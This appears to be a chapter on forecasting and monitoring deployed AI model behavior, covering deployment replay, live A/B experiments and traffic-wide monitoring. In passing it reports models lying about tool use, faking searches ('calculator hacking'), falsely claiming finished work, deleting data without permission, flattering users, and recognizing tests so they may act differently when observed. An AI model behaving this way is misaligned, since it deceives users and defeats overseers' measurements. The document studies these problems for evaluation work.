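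Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviors in each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is strong, but the rates ranged from about one to hundreds per 100,000 responses, so a method could score well just by separating rare behaviors from common ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

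The researchers also compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 changes between successive models in total. The second row below is calculated from the published totals.

| Actual change in prevalence | Replay predicted the direction | Adversarial prompts predicted the direction |
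|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did better than the adversarial prompts only on the large changes. Three of the six large changes that the adversarial prompts missed involved extremist content. No model had failed the adversarial test on that content, so the test could not predict the direction of the change. On the smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, partly because some of those changes were little more than noise. The screening model's relative fall of 1% would be far smaller than most of them.

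### The forecast that nothing would change

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that replay would beat a simple baseline, which assumes that every behavior stays as common as it was under the previous model.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If the forecast was *p* and the behavior appeared *K* times in *N* responses, the score was:

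−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Replay had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

These four behaviors show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
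|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. Chance cannot explain the miss, because the observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases in 200,000 responses, and the forecast rate would produce about three.

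The scoring rule gives common behaviors the most weight. Replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and it would have lost by much more without its success on lying about tools. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it depends so heavily on two or three behaviors.

OpenAI stresses that replay came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 3 of the other 9. This helps explain when the method is useful, but a company does not know before release which behaviors will change that much.

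#### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The researchers then found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the forecasts based on adversarial prompts, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting them made replay compare less favorably with both forecasts. The win counts and p-values come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

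| Forecasts | Beat "no change" | p-value | Beat adversarial prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts existed before release, and they did not significantly beat either rival method. In the final comparison with adversarial prompts, the p-value is just below the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

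### The smallest new behavior an audit should find

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior above a threshold prevalence. To test this, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, so they allowed a 0.5% chance for each of the ten.

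The number of times a rare behavior appears approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected number is *λ*, the requirement is:

P(fewer than 10) = e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2! + … + *λ*⁹/9!) ≤ 0.005

The smallest *λ* that satisfies this is almost exactly 20, so the threshold is:

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.000029, or 2.9 in 100,000

The audit found no new type of behavior, but at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a behavior just below the audit's detection threshold could still occur about 500,000 times a week. A pre-release audit that used fewer conversations would have had a higher threshold, such as 10 in 100,000 with 200,000 replayed responses.

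The calculation's weakest assumption is that the audit never overlooks a behavior that appears ten times. If it recognized only half of occurrences, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000. If it did not recognize the behavior at all, no sample would be large enough. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. But that is one relatively common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the check. An audit that looks for bad responses is also poorly suited to the screening model, because the model's rejections all look normal.

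### How often models recognized a test

A model may be more careful when it recognizes a test, so the researchers used three measures of how well GPT-5.2 distinguished tests from real use.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
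| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector was a separate run of GPT-5.2 asked whether a conversation was real. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, so the first row shows how recognizable the tests were, not whether the model acted differently. The 26.8% figure pools 15 sets of tests for scheming, or covert misbehavior. One set supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%, while eight of the others had rates of zero.

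Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of employees' tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because several models produced the original traffic, the replay may not explain the whole gap between the replayed and original rates. Still, OpenAI can no longer assume that models rarely suspect a replay.

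Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run commands and change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' outputs, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of past outputs. In the June study, a judge model comparing a real and a simulated version side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds. In the later Astra replay, the simulated version was picked as real 42.6% of the time.

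Unexpected events can also make a model suspicious. According to a reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them can trigger suspicion in real use as well as in replays.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users have started writing different things. To separate these errors, after release the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference between the rates in this replay and GPT-5.4's actual rates had to come from the simulation. The change in what users wrote had to account for the difference between this replay and the one using GPT-5.2's conversations.

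The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly blame the use of different software to run the model, which they say they have since fixed. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations still gave a median error of a factor of 1.5 after the fix. The repairs also changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

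Behavior also varied while the same model was in use. For the median behavior, the variation within one deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes occurred between models. OpenAI was updating the model's standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only possible cause. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. The variation also makes small biases harder to detect, because a difference between one model's traffic in December and another's in March could come from a change in use rather than a change in the model.

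### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's private traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They replayed 100,000 conversations through each of three models. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

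Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the predicted and actual rates. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is fair given how old the conversations were. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replayed chats at close to its real rate, although the behavior first appeared long after those chats took place. But the range containing 95% of the predictions included errors of up to a factor of 11, so the method can tell rare failures from common ones but can't measure a slight shift.

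Results were weakest for behaviors tied to tools and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of this kind of work. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

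### What a replay cannot detect

In a replay, no user reads the new response. A model might lean slightly toward one side of an argument in every answer and gradually change what the user asks next. The replay would include only one of those answers, at the end of a conversation that the old model had shaped. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating several turns, but most of the behaviors it tracked are visible in a single response. The GPT-5.6 system card includes long conversations with simulated users about mental health and self-harm. Those users are deliberately difficult, so OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

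Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will do with a new ability. If an update let the screening model interview candidates by voice, past written applications would not show how it treated different accents. OpenAI had already cautioned in its GPT-5.5 system card that such estimates reflect one point in time. Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures, and the researchers hope to catch more of these with the kind of importance sampling described earlier.

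None of the 20 graders checks for political slant or unequal treatment, so a slight slant could appear in thousands of replayed responses without affecting any forecast. OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a model's behavior. A company could therefore add a grader that rates how warmly each answer describes a tax proposal, though the result would be only as precise as the grader's ratings.

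### Replaying the same prompts through two models

A company can make replay more sensitive by giving the same conversations to both the old model and the new one. The users, dates and simulated tools are then identical, and any error that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI now does this. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks through both the new GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's.

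OpenAI does not report how many tasks led to a flag for both models, but McNemar's test gives a clear answer anyway. If there were none, 107 tasks would be discordant and the value would be:

(|73 − 34| − 1)² / 107 = 13.5

This is well above the limit of 3.84. Any overlap would shrink the denominator without changing the difference, so it could only raise the value. The models' unequal awareness of being tested might still have distorted the comparison. But in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags, close to the 53% overall.

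The GPT-5.6 system card got less information from its comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, with a significance threshold of 10% and no correction for testing many behaviors. Up to one in ten unchanged behaviors could therefore appear to have changed. The card reports that false claims of finished work fell by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10%.

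For rare failures, pairing reduces chance variation very little, because two models seldom fail on the same conversation. It helps far more with common decisions. Suppose an unbiased screening model receives an update that lowers the second group's pass rate by half a percentage point, and the two versions disagree on 5% of applications. Replaying 15,700 of that group's past applications through both versions would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The update might simply have become stricter with everyone, so the company should also compare the change with the first group's:

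7.85 × (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.005² = 31,400 applications from each group

That is a fifth of the 157,000 needed to compare the groups under the new version alone. The company would need to know each applicant's group, which its records may not include.

Comparing the new model with an earlier version does not reveal a bias that both share. To find such a bias, the company could replay each application through the new model twice, changing only the name, much as Eloundou and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations.

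## Randomized experiments on live users

A replay shows how a new model would answer, but not what people do after reading the answer. To find that out, a company can run an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, in which it randomly assigns some users to the new model and keeps the others on the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. If they then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the new model is the likely cause.

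### From random assignment to a result

Software usually assigns users to groups with a hash function, which turns each account number into an effectively random number that stays the same on every visit. RedNote, a Chinese social media app, used this method to test a language model in its AI search. Each version received 10% of live traffic over the same period, so that a holiday or news event would affect them all equally (*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, 2026).

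Before the experiment, the company chooses the metric it will use to judge the result. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, where three of them worked, calculate more than 1,000 metrics for every experiment, so about 50 would look significant by chance. The companies use the other metrics to work out the reasons for a result, and pay attention to them only when the p-value is very low, for example below 0.001.

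The new version goes first to a small percentage of users in one data center. The system recalculates the results about every 15 minutes and stops the experiment if an important metric gets much worse. Otherwise, it adds more users, and the final estimate usually uses one or two weeks of data. The early checks catch severe faults but not small biases. Suppose the screening service sent 1% of its applications to a new version with a half-point bias. On the first day, that version would judge about 137 applicants from the second group, and the bias would cause less than one extra rejection.

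The company also checks that the groups have the expected sizes. In one example from Kohavi and colleagues, the groups should have been equal, but 821,588 users had the old version and 815,482 the new one. Chance would produce a split this uneven about twice in a million experiments, so the system would declare the result invalid. The shortfall of 6,106 users is less than 1% of the group, but it can look like a small effect. Suppose half of all users would finish some task with either version, but the new one crashes for 6,106 people who would not have finished, and they are missing from the data. The new version's measured completion rate would then be 50.4% instead of 50.0%.

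Faults in randomization can go unnoticed for years. The Upworthy Research Archive contains 32,487 experiments on headlines from a US media site. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reported that randomization had probably failed for about six months in 2013 and 2014, which may have affected 22% of the experiments. One clue was that competing headlines had received unequal numbers of views. Companies can look for faults in advance with an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version. If far more than 5% of metrics differ significantly, the assignment or the statistics are faulty.

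### How small an effect these experiments can find

*Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had more than 200 experiments running at once by 2013. By 2020, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running over 20,000 a year, though they counted them differently. One visitor to Bing may be in dozens of experiments at the same time, because there would be too few users if each could take part in only one.

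The companies need this volume because small effects can be worth a lot of money. A large search engine that failed to notice a 0.5% relative fall in revenue would lose tens of millions of dollars. Developers are also bad at predicting effects. About two-thirds of the ideas tested at the three companies failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve. A change to Bing's ad titles that staff had rated a low priority was worth over $100 million a year. If developers misjudge intended effects this often, their belief that an update has no harmful side effects is weak evidence that it has none.

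Some recent experiments have found much smaller effects. *SWIM* (2026) tested a new way of ranking videos on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 400 million daily users. Seven-day retention, a measure of how reliably people come back, rose by 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. If daily use rose by the same proportion, about 190,000 more people would open the app each day. The statistics would be the same for an experiment on a language model.

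The screening service has far less traffic. To find out whether an update had widened the gap between the groups by half a point, the company would need four sets of applications, one for each group under each version:

7.85 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.005² = 314,000 applications in each set

The total is about 1.26 million applications, or six and a half weeks of the service's traffic. In the earlier example, replaying past applications through both versions required only 62,800. A live experiment is therefore a poor way to measure the model's decisions alone, but it is useful for measuring what happens after them, such as whether recruiters overrule the model or whom they hire.

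### Using earlier behavior to reduce variance

Much of the chance variation in a live experiment comes from lasting differences between people. Some users send 50 messages a day and others send one a week, whichever model they have. CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data", removes part of this variation by adjusting for what each user did before the experiment.

Let *Y* be a user's result during the experiment and *X* the same measure from the weeks before. The analyst replaces *Y* with:

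*Y* − *θ*(*X* − average *X*)

Random assignment gives both groups the same *X* on average, so this does not change the expected difference between them. The variance of the adjusted result is:

Var(*Y*) − 2*θ* Cov(*X*, *Y*) + *θ*² Var(*X*)

This is smallest when *θ* = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*). Substituting that value gives:

Var(*Y*) − Cov(*X*, *Y*)² / Var(*X*) = Var(*Y*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between a user's earlier and later results. If it is 0.7, the variance falls to 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 of its original value, and an experiment that needed a million users needs 510,000. Deng, Xu and colleagues similarly cut the variance by about half at Bing, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*.

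The earlier measure has to be one that the new version could not have changed, or the adjustment may remove part of the effect. New users have no earlier data, and most job applicants may use a screening service only once. In a hiring experiment, the company could instead adjust for the old model's score on each application, because that score does not depend on which version the applicant was assigned to.

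### The Facebook voting experiment

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues then matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

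People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the experiment directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. This is much less than 0.39% of 60 million because it leaves out people whom the researchers could not have matched to a voting record. They attribute another 280,000 votes to close friends of people who saw the message, for a total of 340,000.

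Even with 61 million people, this experiment was barely large enough to detect an effect. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72, and the minimum detectable effect was about 0.48 points. Only 1% of users were in the control group, and about 63,000 of those would have had a matching voting record. Assigning half of all matched users to the control group would have cut the standard error to about a fifth of its size, but Facebook would have had to withhold the message from that half.

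The estimate of 280,000 indirect votes is less certain. The researchers multiplied a small effect per close friend, 0.22 points, by an average of about ten close friends and then by the number of users. The estimate also depends on their definition of a close friend, which is based on how often two people interacted and which they admit is arbitrary.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher among the 14.5 million matched users assigned to see the messages than among the 150,139 who were not, but the interval ran from −0.05 to +0.40. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, much as CUPED would, raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The interval narrowed only slightly, so the result became significant mainly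 because the estimate rose, which can happen when an adjustment corrects a chance imbalance between groups. The adjustment is legitimate, but analysts should commit to it in advance so that they cannot choose whichever version of the result is significant.

The replication estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them from friends. A university ethics board approved the 2012 design, but the users in these experiments did not volunteer. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* said those in the first experiment took part "unwittingly".

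### The emotional-contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 people saw. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people's own posts became more positive or negative depending on what their friends wrote. For some users, the software hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid some that contained negative words. The chance of a given post being hidden was fixed for each user, at between 10% and 90%. For the control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts chosen at random.

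Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 they wrote, and about four more negative words in every 10,000. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The smallest is published as 0.001, probably a misprint, since the accompanying test statistic implies a value near 0.01. Kramer and colleagues argue that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's size in early 2013.

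The experiment shows that the posts people saw changed the words they used. It is weaker evidence that their moods changed, because the researchers counted words instead of asking people how they felt. They point out that such counts correlate with self-reported well-being, but a correlation across people does not establish that a difference of one word in 1,000 reflects a change in mood.

Most of the criticism concerned consent. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma wrote that Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on research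 with human subjects, but that its methods may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* objects to manipulating content on this scale when the consequences for the people involved are unknown, and studies emotional contagion without manipulating what users see. This avoids the ethical problem but makes the cause harder to establish, since friends may write similar posts because they live through the same events.

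### Live tests of language models

Companies now test changes to language models in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared each new version with the one in use in a seven-day test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. "Engagement breadth" measured how regularly users engaged with the characters, and "engagement depth" measured how much they engaged, counting only people who engaged at all.

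Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The live test of version 12 revealed a failure that offline scoring had missed. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, even though a scoring model trained to predict people's preferences had rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on real users' prompts.

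The depth metric can mislead because the new version can change who engages at all. If it drove away the most casual users, average depth would rise without anyone using the product more. The Facebook replication had a similar problem. A phone notification had drawn some people in the message group to the site, so the researchers could not fairly compare the groups using only people who had logged in.

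Other companies have reported smaller changes. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) compared a specially trained version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-V3 on 10% of a shopping platform's traffic for two weeks. *SERM* (2026) tested a small search model trained to imitate a larger language model. *WeSearch* (2026) tested a new retrieval system for the Chinese app WeChat on all search traffic for a month, to check that gains seen after one week would last.

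| Change tested | Metric | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping model | Sales value after a click | +5.07% | 3.21% to 6.93% |
| Shopping model | Active users | +1.99% | 0.71% to 3.27% |
| Small search model | Negative feedback | −1.21% | p = 0.0001 |
| Small search model | 14-day retention | +0.036% | p = 0.028 |
| WeChat retrieval | Article clicks per user | +2.27% | p < 0.05 |

The interval for active users implies a minimum detectable effect of about 1.8%, so the shopping experiment would probably have missed a relative change of 0.5%. The retention result for the small search model, one of four published metrics, would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% but not the Bonferroni correction.

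An experiment can give an unclear result even with a large sample. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a test of a new AI presenter on nearly two million visitors to Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. It reports more views of product pages but gives no p-values or confidence intervals. The two versions compared also differed in several components, so the experiment could not show how much of the change was due to the language model.

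### What a live experiment misses

Apart from negative feedback, all the results above concern engagement or sales. A company could test the screening model just as carefully by recording how much time recruiters saved and how many employers renewed their contracts. Neither metric would change if the model rejected an extra 0.5% of one group. A harmful version can even do better in an A/B test, as when users in OpenAI's tests preferred a model that turned out to flatter them.

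Experiments can also easily miss effects that build up slowly. If a slightly slanted model takes six months to change someone's opinion, a two-week experiment will end too early. Companies can keep a holdout, a group that stays on the old version for longer, and compare it with everyone else. But a holdout only helps if the company measures the right outcome, and chat logs seldom show what users believe or how they vote. Persuasion trials are better suited to measuring these outcomes because they ask people directly.

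Experiments can also affect people outside the group that received the new version. In Facebook's 2010 experiment, nearly everyone in the control group had friends who saw the voting message, so comparing the two groups could not reveal votes gained through friends. The researchers had to estimate those separately. Similarly, job applicants rejected by employers using a new model may apply to employers using the old one, where the added competition could lower other applicants' chances. The control group would then no longer show what would have happened without the new model.

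A live comparison of two versions, like a replay through both, cannot reveal a bias they share. Small changes can also add up unnoticed when a company compares each version only with the last. Over Meta's 15 versions, the share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, or roughly one percentage point per version. Nie and colleagues consider this an improvement, but an unwanted slant could grow just as gradually.

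To detect a shared bias, the company can randomize the suspected cause instead of the model version. It could hide applicants' names from the model in a random half of applications and check whether the gap between the groups shrinks. This would also show whether hiding names changes who gets hired, which a replay cannot do.

### Exposing people to a suspected harm

*Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* points out that large technology companies run tens of thousands of experiments a year and that most people do not notice them. Kohavi and colleagues note that in medicine, some people regard randomized tests of minor changes to usual care as quality improvement rather than research. That view is reasonable for a test of a new button color, but much harder to defend when the company already suspects that one version will harm some users.

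The best argument for such an experiment is that releasing the model without a control group may do more harm. In the live test of the screening model described above, the new version would screen 314,000 applicants from the second group. If it lowered their pass rate by half a percentage point, 1,570 of them would lose an interview. A full release would deny interviews to 25,000 in a year, and without a control group the company might never find out. But the 1,570 would be enrolled without their consent and would gain nothing from the result. A replay could measure the same gap without denying anyone an interview, so the company should try that first.

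A live experiment is even harder to justify when the failure is rare but severe. To find out whether an update has doubled the rate of dangerous instructions from one to two per 100,000 responses, a company would need about 2.4 million responses from each version. If the rate had doubled, the experiment would produce about 24 extra dangerous responses.

The problem is smaller if the suspected bias is already in the model people use. The company can then give a corrected version to a random half of users, which leaves nobody worse off if the correction works. It can also use a multi-armed bandit, which assigns more and more users to whichever version seems to be doing better.

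### How large the test should be

*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) calculates how many people to test when the aim is the best total outcome for everyone affected, including those in the test. A company tries two versions on *n* people each, then gives the version with the better average result to everyone else. A larger test makes the choice more reliable but puts more people on the worse version.

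Let *N* be the total number of people, *s* the standard deviation of individual results, and *σ* the standard deviation of the average results that the company expects different versions to have. The two versions then differ by 2*σ*/√π on average, so the *n* people given the worse one lose a total of 2*nσ*/√π. The expected loss from choosing the wrong version afterwards is roughly *Ns*²/(2√π *σn*) when the test is fairly large. The sum of these two losses is smallest when:

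*n* ≈ (*s* / 2*σ*) × √*N*

The best test size therefore grows with the square root of the number of people affected. Feit and Berman give the exact formula under the assumption that results and expectations follow normal distributions:

*n* = √[(*N*/4)(*s*/*σ*)² + (¾(*s*/*σ*)²)²] − ¾(*s*/*σ*)²

They apply it to a website with 100,000 visitors, where about 68% of visitors click, *s* is 0.466 and *σ* is 0.03. The best test has 2,284 visitors per version. A conventional test designed to find a 2% relative improvement would need 18,468 per version and would lead to 476 fewer clicks overall, because it shows the worse version to more people. The smaller test picks the wrong version 10% of the time, but mostly when the two are so similar that few clicks are lost.

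Suppose the company has two screening models that pass the first group at the same rate, and it wants the one that passes more of the second group. If it expects them to differ by half a point on average, the formula gives these test sizes:

| Second-group applicants affected | Applicants per version in the test | Share of all applicants in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,300 | 25% |
| 5 million | 117,000 | 4.7% |
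| 500 million | 1.25 million | 0.5% |

When a model has more users, a larger test is worthwhile, though it includes a smaller share of them. At 5 million applicants, the best test includes somewhat fewer than the 157,000 applicants per version that a conventional test would need to detect a half-point difference.

Test and roll was designed to maximize profit, so it treats a loss to one person as fully offset by an equal gain to another. The company may decide that it owes more to people it exposes to a suspected harm without asking them. The method also shows only which version is better. If both models reject too many of the second group, the company will pick the less biased one without learning whether it is acceptable.

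## Monitoring deployed models across all their traffic

Once a model is in use, its developer can measure what it does in real conversations instead of predicting it. Developers usually have a grader label a random sample of conversations, then correct the flagged share for the grader's errors.

A developer may check all of a model's traffic for serious failures. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use in which the model operates tools, which required significant compute. This works for failures that a monitor can recognize in one conversation, such as deleting a user's files. It would not catch the screening model's bias, which can be seen only by comparing many decisions.

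### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A grader finds only what its instructions describe. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for patterns nobody had anticipated (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any that still contain private information.

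Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

The privacy rules limit what such a tool can find, since a bias that affects only a small group may fall in a cluster that the system discards. The rules also don't mathematically guarantee privacy. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's privacy depends on how its language model behaves, and proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which strictly limits how much one person's data can change the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries.

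Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only the summaries and totals. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require many more users per cluster, which will also hide more small groups.

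Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to use the clusters to measure prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, they will get an answer even when nothing did, and the summaries tend to overstate safety problems. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford group's results because the question's wording had probably produced misleading clusters. Clio's published accuracy figures don't resolve these problems, because they apply to topics and not to judgments about a model's behavior. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with graders that choose from fixed categories.

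### What the published rates count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress and how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines. The last column below is calculated from the published scores on a test of deliberately difficult conversations.

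| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor responses, live use | Fall in poor responses, difficult test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% |

The first two columns of figures describe users rather than the model, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot that had no part in causing their distress. The user and message rates also have different denominators. One worrying conversation is enough for a user to be counted for that week, whatever their other messages are about. For suicide, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

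Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the user rates by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other categories. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February. If the rate for psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, the number of people with those signs would have risen by 70,000 without any change in the model or its users' health.

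OpenAI gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these rates, and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It accepts some false positives in its detection system to miss fewer real cases. Judging the model's responses is also difficult. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

#### Political bias in live responses

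OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. At the mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that could mean up to 1.8 million biased responses a week. The estimate covers all responses, including answers about software and recipes, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

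The estimate came from GPT-5 Thinking, which graded a sample of real responses for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering one side more fully. The grader gives scores from 0 to 1, and even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI must therefore have used a cutoff to decide which responses showed bias, but it does not publish one. A slight slant could stay below that cutoff in every political answer and never raise the estimated rate.

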